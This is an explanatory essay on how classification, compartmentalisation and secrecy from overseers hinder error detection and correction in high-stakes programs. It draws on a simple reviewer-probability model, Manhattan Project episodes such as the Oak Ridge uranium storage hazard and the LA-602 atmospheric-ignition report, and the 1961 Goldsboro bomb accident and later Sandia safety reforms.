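# How extreme secrecy affects the detection and correction of errors in high-stakes technology programs

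## What counts as extreme secrecy, and how do programs normally catch mistakes?

Governments have developed nuclear weapons, biological weapons, spy satellites and code-breaking systems under rules that decide who may know about the work. The rules exist to keep adversaries from copying or countering it. They also determine who can notice, report, check and fix mistakes, which in these programs can kill many people. The same trade-off would arise if a government put the development of the most capable artificial intelligence under national-security secrecy.

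### Classification, compartments and access lists

The United States sets most of its secrecy rules by presidential order. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still defined these rules in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). ISOO is part of the National Archives and checks how agencies apply the order.

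A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people with a security clearance. Under the U.S. executive order on classification, officials may classify information only if they reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security and can describe the damage. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, correspond to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage. Nuclear weapon design falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes such information secret from the moment someone produces it, without anyone having to decide to classify it.

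To see a classified file, a person needs both a clearance at its level and a "need to know", which means an official has determined that she requires that specific information for an authorised government task. This is a sensible protection against spies, but it can make mistakes harder to catch, because a person who has never heard of a hazard cannot show that she needs to know about it.

Compartmentalisation means dividing a program so that each person learns only what their own task requires. Its strictest American form is the special access program, a classified program with a named access list and tighter limits than its classification level requires. The Joint Security Commission's *Classification Management* (1994) traced the growth of these programs in the 1980s to a loss of faith in ordinary classification, which seemed unable to limit which cleared people saw what. *Rethinking Classification*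 (1997), from a commission created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, counted about 150 special access programs approved by the Defense Department, down from 200 in the late 1980s, and roughly 300 intelligence compartments, down from 800. It adds that these totals omit the many subcompartments inside the programs.

Some programs are "black", meaning their existence is secret. Some of those are also "waived", or exempt from the standard reports to Congress. The chair and ranking member of the relevant committees, and occasionally a few others, learn of these waived programs only through oral briefings.

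These rules create three kinds of secrecy. Secrecy from outsiders keeps the work from the public, the press, foreign governments and scientists without clearances, and ordinary classification is enough to create it. Secrecy between insiders, which is the purpose of compartments, keeps people in one part of a program from seeing the work of another. Secrecy from overseers keeps the work from people whose job is to check it, such as legislators, inspectors and auditors. The 2009 order allows an agency head to limit ISOO's access to a special access program to the office's director and one colleague, or, for the most sensitive programs, to the director alone. Many organisations have only secrecy from outsiders. A drug company, for example, hides its research from rivals but shows it to a regulator. Secrecy is extreme when a program has all three kinds.

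### Secrecy as regulation

The Moynihan Commission's central idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation, one that governs what people may know rather than what they may do. According to the commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, the public cannot learn how far these rules reach or what they cover, as it can with ordinary regulations.

Moynihan explained why this matters in his *Chairman's Foreword*. From 1935 the US government published its regulations in one place, and from 1946 citizens had a procedure for questioning them and going to court. People therefore complain about bad public rules, but someone harmed by a secrecy rule may not know it exists. In his 1997 *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, he told the Senate that this parallel system of secrecy rules could do far more damage than the ordinary one if it malfunctioned. The commission accepted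 that some secrecy saves lives and proposed a law to define and limit the rest. Congress and the agencies largely ignored the proposal, as Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026).

The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error. It also encourages people with access to classified information to challenge secrecy labels they think are improper, protects them from retribution and gives them a right of appeal. But these challenges concern only the label on a document, so an engineer who finds a cracked valve needs another way to report it.

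### Five steps from mistake to repair

Fixing a mistake normally takes five steps. Someone notices a problem and reports it, a person with the wider picture works out what it means, someone with authority orders a change, and the change reaches every place that needs it. Error detection covers the steps until someone recognises that the mistake matters, and error correction covers the rest. Secrecy can interrupt any of these steps.

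The chance that someone notices an error depends on how many people look for it and how different they are from one another. Keeping a program secret from outsiders excludes university scientists, rival firms and foreign specialists, who are the least likely to share the program's assumptions. Dividing the work into compartments can also hide a hazard that people would recognize only by combining facts held by different teams. At the wartime uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for example, workers stored enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Overseers also cannot inspect a program if they don't know it exists.

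The next step is reporting the error. An engineer with a doubt would often first ask an outside expert whether it is reasonable, but classification can make asking an offence. Inside the program, she may not know which team to tell. The Joint Security Commission noted that people working on a technology may be unaware that another agency has an unacknowledged program in the same area. If no inspector is on the access list, her report goes only to the managers whose work she is criticising.

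Uncertainty about what staff may say makes this worse. They use classification guides to check what is secret, and ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) found eight of nine guides from three agencies deficient. Two did not give the classification level of each item, and three lacked specific reasons or left too much to the reader's judgement. An unclear guide gives a cautious employee a good reason to keep quiet about a fault, though the sample was small and ISOO did not look for cases of this.

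Interpretation suffers most from compartments, because by design few people see the wider picture. Moynihan thought the Soviet Union fell partly because its leaders lacked information. He also suspected that secrecy from outsiders has a subtler effect, in that people who work among secrets come to disregard open information. His example was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, which relied on a popular revolt against Fidel Castro. A year earlier the social scientist Lloyd Free had surveyed 1,000 Cubans and concluded that they overwhelmingly supported Castro. The results were public, and US agencies had copies, but Moynihan suspected that officials would have given the survey more weight if it had been secret. That is a guess, and wishful thinking would explain their failure to heed it about as well. Secrecy also limits oversight, because a legislator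 who has heard of a program only by word of mouth cannot offer a second opinion on its data.

A person who understands a fault may lack the power to fix it. In an open program, the press, the courts and voters can push a reluctant manager to act. Secrecy from outsiders removes that pressure, and secrecy from overseers keeps a committee from withholding money until the fault is repaired. Compartments can also keep evidence of a fault from the official who controls the faulty part. Even managers who have the relevant information may not act on it. The Joint Security Commission described how two military services and the Department of Energy ran programs using the same technology under three different levels of protection. The three managers knew of one another's programs but refused to agree on a common standard, and the special access rules left them free to refuse.

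The last step requires a list of every place that relies on the same design or belief. Such a list is hard to draw up when, as the Moynihan Commission found, one agency may fund a program that another manages, making it difficult even to count the programs. The Joint Security Commission warned that the government might pay several times for one technology under separate secret programs. It could just as easily repeat a mistake in several programs, and a repair in one would not reach the others. An overseer with access to all of them could tell the others about the problem. Classification also keeps the problem hidden from any civilian factories that use similar equipment.

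Going through the steps also helps show how much of a failure to blame on secrecy. If the manager had the facts but pressed on to meet a deadline, the cause was haste. If a subordinate had the facts but was afraid to contradict a superior, the cause was hierarchy. If nobody knew of the hazard, the cause was ignorance, although secrecy may have excluded someone who would have discovered it. Secrecy is most clearly to blame when one person knew a fact, another needed it, and a secrecy rule kept them from sharing it.

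### A small model of reviewers

The first step depends strongly on how many people are allowed to review a design. Suppose a design contains an error and each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of spotting it. The probability that all *n* reviewers miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 reviewers and about 0.004%, or one in 28,500, for 200.

Now suppose that 10% of errors are of a kind that no reviewer in the pool would see, perhaps because they all trained in the same place and share an assumption. The chance that all n reviewers miss an error becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ, which is 42% for 20 reviewers and 10% for 200. Adding more of the same kind of reviewer cannot bring it below 10%. Only a different kind would help, and secrecy from outsiders tends to exclude them.

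Dividing a program into compartments can reduce error detection more than having a small pool of reviewers does. Suppose that spotting an error takes two facts, and that each fact falls at random into one of ten compartments. Both land in the same compartment 10% of the time (three facts would do so 1% of the time). With 20 reviewers in each compartment, there is a 64% chance that one of them spots the error when both facts are there, so the overall chance of catching it is 6.4%. The table gives the resulting miss rates, excluding errors that nobody would see.

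| Reviewers | Error visible from one fact | Error that takes two facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20, with access to everything | 36% missed | 36% missed |
| 200, with access to everything | 0.004% missed | 0.004% missed |
| 200, split among ten compartments | 36% missed | 94% missed |

On these assumptions, 20 people with full access catch two-fact errors ten times as often as 200 people in compartments. A program could therefore recover much of its ability to find mistakes by letting a small group see the whole program, while still staying closed to outsiders.

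The model leaves out a good deal. Real reviewers read one another's conclusions and relax when they think somebody else has checked, so their chances of catching an error are not independent. The 5% also varies with reviewers' expertise and time. Twenty specialists with a month each may do better than 200 people who glance at a summary, and publishing a design does not mean that anyone reads it. Managers try to keep related facts together rather than scatter them at random, which makes one in ten too pessimistic for hazards that they foresaw, though perhaps not for hazards that they didn't. People also talk across compartments, against the rules. Finally, the model does not account for differences in how serious errors are, false alarms, the four later steps or the value of what secrecy protects.

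### Why the known cases are not a fair sample

Secrecy also distorts the historical record that we would use to test this reasoning. A large explosion is hard to hide, and the inquiry that follows may make the program's files public. But the only record of a fault that an engineer found and fixed may be a memo in a classified archive, and undiscovered faults don't appear in the record at all.

Invented figures show how large the distortion could be. Suppose secret programs make 200 errors, correct 180, and suffer accidents from the other 20. If 5% of the corrections and 80% of the accidents become public, historians see 9 corrections and 16 accidents. They would conclude that secret programs fail to correct 64% of their errors, when the true figure is 10%. Undiscovered faults have the opposite effect, since another 100 of them would raise the true figure to 40% and add nothing to the public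 record. A count of known cases therefore cannot show how often secret programs fail, or whether they fail more often than open ones, though a well-documented case can still show which step failed and why.

The record also covers old programs better than recent ones. Under the 2009 order, most information stays classified for ten years, or up to 25 if an official thinks it necessary, and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer.

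Even basic figures about the secrecy system are missing. In 1994 the CIA declared that the cost of its classification work was classified. By 2009 five other intelligence bodies had taken the same position, as Steven Aftergood reported in *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs* (2009). The last government-wide count of classification decisions covers 2017, for which ISOO reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which people apply or copy an earlier decision. Harper writes that ISOO then stopped publishing the count because the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent to use.

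## Did compartmentalisation hide dangers inside the Manhattan Project?

From September 1942, General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He divided the work by place and task. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in bombs, from ordinary uranium. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, the other bomb material. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

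Groves compartmentalised the project so that a spy or a careless talker could give away only one piece of the work. *Manhattan District History*, the official record of Los Alamos, explains that the army already protected secrets this way (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). Groves applied it widely. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein noted in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that most of them did not know its purpose.

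Most of the project was construction and factory work. Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of the spending, and Hanford and Oak Ridge for about 80%. According to Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Groves regarded the scientists' work as only one of many critical components. That helps explain why he didn't organise the whole project the way physicists preferred.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

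*Los Alamos From Below*, a memoir by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes the best-known danger that this policy hid. Feynman led a small group of theorists at Los Alamos. Oak Ridge had just begun to produce traces of uranium-235, but its staff kept failing to measure how much their samples contained, even with instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, asked to go and watch them work. The army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place.

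Segrè insisted and eventually went. As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a tank of green liquid, which was uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it might explode, which they had not considered.

The army had considered this danger but had used the wrong number. Officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required (Feynman remembered 20 kilograms or so) and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material. They did not know that much less is needed in water. In a chain reaction, neutrons from one splitting nucleus split others, and water slows neutrons down, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. Feynman put the amount needed in water at less than a tenth of the dry amount, then corrected himself to a hundredth. The true ratio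 lies between the two, since a bare sphere of uranium-235 metal needs nearly 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, while less than one kilogram is enough in a water solution with more water around it.

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note every place where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be brought together, one for solutions and the other, Feynman's, for dry powder. Feynman then flew to Oak Ridge with the results and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. The remedies were simple: adding cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes further apart.

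A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them. He also passed on Oppenheimer's warning that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the process worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then formed groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the equipment.

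A few months later two engineers showed Feynman blueprints for a new plant in which no single stuck valve was supposed to cause a dangerous build-up. He could not read the drawings, so to find out what one symbol meant, he pointed at it and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a fault they had missed. Feynman picked that valve by luck, but the engineers could recognise the fault because they now knew what a build-up would do.

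Secrecy clearly prevented error detection in this case. The physicists knew about slow neutrons, and the plant staff knew where the tanks stood. Recognising the danger required both facts, as in the harder case of the reviewer model. The army's rule stopped the two groups from sharing them, and Segrè connected them only because he was at the plant about a different problem.

Feynman was a practised storyteller recalling events from decades earlier, so his account needs checking. The official record supports the background to his story. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that Los Alamos needed to know how the production plants measured their material, that the army restricted contact between the sites, and that Oppenheimer got permission to visit Oak Ridge only in November 1943. A biography by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that Feynman helped engineers at Oak Ridge calculate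 safe storage, though its writer may have relied on Feynman. The conversations he described are harder to confirm.

Feynman said the staff had never heard of any of this physics, but that cannot have been true of everyone at Oak Ridge. *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor* (Snell and Weinberg, 1964) recounts that physicists started a reactor there on 4 November 1943. People who understood chain reactions were therefore working a few miles from the separation plant, probably before Feynman arrived, which makes the failure to tell the plant's staff look worse.

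He also said the plant would have blown up, but a chain reaction in a tank of liquid releases a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby without destroying the building as a bomb would. On 16 June 1958, wash water ran into a uranium nitrate solution at Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, and started a chain reaction with about 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists no physical damage and a cost of $1,000. The hazard Segrè noticed was real, and explaining it to the wartime staff did not permanently remove it.

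### Free discussion at Los Alamos

Many of the scientists Oppenheimer recruited had already done secret war work and strongly opposed compartmentalisation. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the scientists reached a bargain with the army that allowed free discussion inside the laboratory in exchange for tighter isolation from everyone outside. Oppenheimer, rather than an officer, set the laboratory's security policy. The library's rule was to withhold nothing that would help someone work more effectively.

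The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium, where scientists could learn about problems and progress across Los Alamos. Groves complained that the discussions covered too much of the wider project. According to a Department of Energy history, he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and Chicago, where physicists developed the reactors. Los Alamos needed the schedules to plan its work, and its governing board complained that "blind operation" would cause unnecessary delays.

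It is hard to show that the colloquium caught a dangerous error. Hawkins and colleagues valued it mainly for giving people a sense of common responsibility. Their better examples are of mistakes and gaps that visiting specialists helped to correct. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who first visited in December 1943, found that the staff were so busy with small problems that they had neglected the fission process itself, which made some important predictions unreliable. His questions led to new experiments. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids, explained that the boundary between two materials becomes unstable when the lighter one pushes the heavier. This mattered to the design of the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze its core. Most of the staff were nuclear physicists with little experience of fluids, so Taylor could see problems that another nuclear physicist might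 have missed.

Rank affected discussion even when scientists could speak freely. Bohr's son told Feynman that Bohr wanted to try out ideas on him first, because the senior scientists agreed with everything Bohr said.

Feynman also described what happened when junior staff learned the purpose of their work. The army had assigned young technicians to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Not all of this gain came from the explanation, since Feynman had also replaced a distracted supervisor and the group had begun running several problems at once. But the technicians devised some of the improvements themselves. They noticed that a wrong number affected only nearby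 cards at first, so they could recalculate a small set around the mistake while the main calculation continued. This would have been much harder to work out without knowing what the cards represented.

Los Alamos's buyers in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago were not allowed to know anything about the laboratory's work. If a supplier offered a plastic part instead of a metal one, the buyer would see no reason to refuse, even if chemical composition was all that mattered to the scientist. To check, a buyer in New York had to send the question through the Los Angeles office and then the Los Alamos procurement office. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that such mistakes happened "again and again".

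Knowing the physics was still not enough to keep people safe. Los Alamos had four accidents with chain reactions between July 1945 and May 1946, two of them fatal. In the last, on 21 May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell around a plutonium core by hand to show a colleague the procedure when the assembly released a burst of radiation that killed him. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents*, blamed poor planning, weak controls and a familiarity that led people to disregard the danger. Slotin had helped start the Oak Ridge reactor in 1943, so secrecy had not hidden the hazard from him, but the laboratory lacked independent review and firm rules for dangerous experiments.

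### The plutonium gun and the Hanford reactor

In early 1944 Los Alamos was planning a plutonium bomb that worked like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another to start the chain reaction. The pieces had to meet before a stray neutron set off the reaction, or the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. The first tiny samples of plutonium, made with particle accelerators, gave off few enough neutrons for a fast gun to work.

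In spring 1944 Segrè's group tested plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor and found a much higher rate of spontaneous fission, in which nuclei split on their own and release neutrons, than in earlier samples. In a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often. Hanford's plutonium would spend longer in a reactor and contain even more plutonium-240. No practical gun could fire the pieces of plutonium together fast enough, so Oppenheimer abandoned the gun design in July 1944.

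Scientists at Los Alamos caught this error through a measurement they could make because Oak Ridge had sent them reactor plutonium. Open discussion probably helped more with correcting the error than with finding it. The division leaders already understood one another's work, and in August they reorganised the laboratory and moved much of its staff to implosion, which became the design of the plutonium bomb. Under stricter compartmentalisation, people designing a gun might not have known that an alternative existed, or how they could contribute to it.

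Hanford's first large reactor failed for a different reason. Soon after it started up in September 1944, its power began to fall, and within a day the reaction stopped. Some hours later it could run again, but then the same thing happened. John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, concluded from the timing that fission was producing iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons so strongly that it stopped the reaction until enough of it had decayed.

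The physicists in Chicago had planned a reactor with about 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers trusted the calculations less than the physicists did and built 2,004 to leave a wide safety margin, despite complaints that their caution was causing delays. Loading the extra tubes supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon and saved the reactor. Nobody had noticed the problem earlier because previous reactors had run at too little power, not because of secrecy.

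### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes a meeting of nine theorists in Berkeley, California, in the summer of 1942 to discuss the bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who later called it "the ultimate catastrophe". Further calculations soon persuaded Teller and the others that it could not happen.

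In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They compared the energy fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, because the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus each second is ½N⟨σv⟩Q, where N is the density of nitrogen nuclei, ⟨σv⟩ measures how often they collide and react, and Q is the energy from each reaction.

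Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed that nearly every close collision between them would cause a reaction, and they used a high value for the energy released. They still found that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions produced it at every temperature they considered. The margin was smallest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. By their figures, heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature would require the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium, even if all the energy went into the air, and they expected at most 1% of it to do so. Even if the air got that hot, they argued, collisions between electrons and light would drain more energy and stop the reaction.

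The answer was right, but very few people could check it. Ord points out that secrecy prevented any external review and that the scientists wanted the bomb to work, which might have biased them. The group also could not freely consult its closest allies, even though British theorists were then somewhat ahead of the Americans in analysing the bomb, according to Hawkins and colleagues. When Oppenheimer wrote to the British physicist Rudolf Peierls about the Berkeley work in November 1942, he could not mention the hydrogen bomb, the idea that had led Teller to this worry, because of secrecy.

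LA-602 ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. By then the United States had tested a bomb and dropped two on Japan. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a second group of cleared physicists to analyse the problem independently, or a "red team" to make the best case against going ahead, neither of which would have required publishing anything.

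Ord supports his concern with a later mistake. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they predicted. This is good evidence that leading experts can make serious errors in nuclear calculations. But unlike the Bravo team, the physicists in 1946 treated uncertain reactions as dangerous. That gave their conclusion some protection against gaps in their knowledge, though not against a mechanism that none of them had thought of.

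### Did compartments delay the bomb?

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, became a leading critic of compartmentalisation. In September 1942 he sent his colleagues a memorandum titled "What is wrong with us?", in which he warned of disaster if Germany built the bomb first (opening reprinted in Los Alamos Science, 1983). He later argued that compartmentalisation had delayed the American bomb because people who held related facts could not put them together.

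Szilard had also done more than anyone to persuade physicists to stop publishing their results. His position was consistent, because he wanted secrecy from Germany but free discussion among the people building the bomb.

The best evidence for his complaint comes from before Groves took over. For two years the American program overlooked the fast-neutron uranium bomb, the kind that works, until British scientists pointed it out in 1941. Britain had sent a report, but Lyman Briggs, who led the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of it only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources, so poor management explains at least part of the delay.

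Groves, by contrast, wrote in his 1962 memoir that compartmentalisation had made the project more efficient, because it kept people working on their own tasks instead of other people's. The project did produce two kinds of bomb within three years of his appointment, but it also spent more than 100 times as much in those years as in the three before, so its speed is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy. The experience of the calculating group and the buyers suggests that he underestimated what people lose when they don't know the purpose of their work. Nobody has shown whether his rules delayed the project overall, or by how many months.

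### Congress, leaks and spies

Officials deliberately kept the project secret from Congress. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending a request for money before Congress would ruin the project's secrecy. Roosevelt paid for the early work from funds under his own control. Wellerstein recounts that officials turned away legislators who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman, and later told a small group of legislators about the project so that they would approve the money and keep other members quiet. Bush had estimated a cost of $400 million, and the final bill was about $2 billion. An informed Congress could have asked why the cost had grown fivefold, or why a weapon meant to deter Germany was now intended for use against Japan, though it might not have caught a technical mistake.

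Leaks were common despite the rules. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites the project's official history, which says security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 investigators looked into clergymen in the South who had mentioned uranium-235 in their sermons, and traced the reference to a harmless Bible college pamphlet.

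The Soviet Union learned far more about the bomb than Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave it detailed plans of the implosion bomb. Tighter compartments at Los Alamos might have limited what he learned, which is the best argument for Groves's policy. But Fuchs needed much of this information for his job. Other spies included a machinist at Los Alamos and a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. Ord cites estimates that espionage helped the Soviet Union build its bomb one to two years sooner.

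Secrecy seems to have worked better against Germany, though Wellerstein attributes this largely to weak German intelligence. German physicists made a measurement error that convinced them graphite would not work in a reactor, and they never discovered it. The American results might have revealed the mistake, but Szilard had persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish them. Yet Soviet scientists had published relevant work on graphite, which the Germans apparently missed.

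Spying helped Soviet scientists correct their errors. They had assumed that a reactor should contain an even mixture of uranium and the material that slows its neutrons, until espionage showed them in 1943 that this was wrong. They also learned from an American censorship mistake. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, which accidentally mentioned the poisoning problem that had stopped the Hanford reactor. Censors removed the sentence from the next version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line, and the deletion showed them that the problem was important.

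## Why did known faults in American nuclear weapons and plants last for decades?

Workers at wartime Oak Ridge stored uranium dangerously because nobody had told them what the physicists knew. After the war, engineers in the American weapons program found serious faults and explained them to thousands of people with clearances, but some went uncorrected for more than fifteen years.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants in 1947. It designed and built the bombs, while the armed services stored and flew them. Its weapons work passed to a successor agency in 1975 and to the Department of Energy in 1977. Sandia, a laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, designed most of the bombs' electrical and mechanical parts, including the switches meant to prevent an accidental explosion.

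### Two bombs at Goldsboro

Early bombs were easier to keep safe because crews stored the nuclear core apart from the explosives. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" bombs, which kept the core inside permanently and so depended on switches for safety. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that in August 1958 a briefer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". Carl Carlson, the young physicist who apparently drafted Sandia's 1959 safety study, was less sure. He had to collect accident records from reluctant armed services, and he recommended that every accident report go to the Atomic Energy Commission through a regular channel.

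On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. Each bomb could explode with the force of nearly 4 million tons of TNT, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

To drop a Mark 39 on purpose, the crew pulled out its safety pins with a cord from the cockpit and sent a 28-volt signal that turned a switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm". The rest happened automatically as the bomb fell. At Goldsboro the twisting aircraft pulled out the pins. As the first bomb dropped away, its generator started, its parachute opened and its 42-second timer ran down. The impact with the ground crushed a switch in its nose, which sent the signal to fire. But the arming switch was still on "safe", so the firing circuit had no charge and the bomb did not explode.

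The second bomb's parachute failed, and it hit the ground before its timer finished. The recovery team dug its arming switch out of the mud and found it pointing to "arm". Sandia's engineers later established that the impact had turned the indicator and broken the contacts, so this bomb had been further from exploding than the first. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret documents through information requests, published Sandia's analysis in 2014 and at first misidentified which bomb had come closer to exploding. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who had written a history of nuclear accidents, pointed out the mistake, and the archive corrected it within two days.

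According to Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013), Sandia's own engineers have said that the first Goldsboro bomb could be seen as having worked as designed, because a safeguard stopped it, or as having lost every safeguard but one. The disagreement depends on how reliable the last switch was. Parker Jones, a Sandia supervisor, wrote in 1969 that this simple low-voltage switch was all that had prevented a catastrophe, and he thought a short circuit in a mid-air break-up could credibly have armed the bomb. Sandia engineers also knew of some 30 occasions on which switches of this kind had operated by accident. Those incidents came from faulty equipment and human error rather than crashes, so they show that the switch could operate unintentionally but not how likely that was at Goldsboro.

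Jones was commenting on a popular account by the physicist Ralph Lapp, who had greatly overstated the bombs' power. Jones's corrections were not public until Schlosser obtained them in 2013. For 44 years the public had an exaggerated story, and sceptics who dismissed it could not know that an expert inside the program shared Lapp's basic worry.

Secrecy had little to do with the state of the two bombs that night. In January 1960 the program had approved a better arming switch, designed to keep the bomb's low-voltage battery from starting while the switch was on "safe", but these two bombs did not have it yet. After the crash the military withdrew the unmodified Mark 39s from alert until they had the new switch. But the switch blocked only one of the paths that stray electricity could take. Weeks later another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, and the battery in one of its modified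 bombs started anyway, probably through a short circuit.

### The 1968 limits

Bomber crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 scattered plutonium and led to a wider review. On 14 March 1968, Carl Walske set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. He chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's link with the AEC. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces his limits for bombs.

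| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the crew sends the signal to pre-arm the bomb | 1 in 1 billion over a bomb's lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, before that signal | 1 in 1 million per accident or exposure |
| After that signal, where the explosion would endanger the aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |

The United States then had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. If each had exactly met the first limit, the chance of an accidental explosion over the life of the stockpile would have been about 3 in 100,000. Thirty accidents, each with a risk exactly at the second limit, would have added about another 3 in 100,000.

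The second limit was very strict for a bomb like the Mark 39. Both bombs at Goldsboro lost their pins, and if crashes usually did that, the arming switch alone would have had to prevent a detonation in all but about one crash in a million. Nobody knew how often a short circuit would arm the switch in a crash. If it happened in just one crash in a thousand, and the rest of the sequence followed as it did for the first bomb, the risk would be a thousand times the limit.

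A good safety record could not show that the weapons were safe enough either. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, rightly called the record "perfect" in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a 1990 response to questions from Congress. But 30 accidents without a nuclear explosion would be weak evidence that the risk per accident was below one in a million. Even if each accident had a 9.5% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through all 30 without one.

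Walske's limits covered failures of a bomb's own parts "in the absence of any input signals" other than specified ones, such as monitoring signals. Read literally, this wording excluded the stray voltage that Jones feared. Walske also wrote the limits for the requirements documents of new weapons, so they did not require anyone to rebuild old ones.

Sandia set up a group to study what happens to a bomb in a fire or crash. Its engineers learned that charred plastic and melted solder could carry current around an open switch. They responded by enclosing the firing parts behind an electrical barrier and controlling the current into it with a "strong link", a switch that lets current through only after receiving a coded signal that stray electricity is very unlikely to reproduce. Inside the barrier they put a "weak link", a part needed for firing that fails at a lower temperature than the strong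 link. In a fire, the weak link should therefore fail first and disable the bomb before the strong link fails.

### Peurifoy's campaign

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk and that the older ones needed the new system. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) gives the fullest account of what followed. William Stevens ran nuclear safety work at Sandia and sided with Peurifoy, so his descriptions of opponents' motives warrant some caution, though surviving letters support much of his chronology.

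Peurifoy first had to persuade his own laboratory. At a meeting of its senior managers in February 1974, two vice presidents objected that a refit would imply Sandia had made mistakes. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money should go to research. Everyone in the room could hear the technical case, but they turned the proposal down. In April, Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took it to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's weapons program, but he did not act on it.

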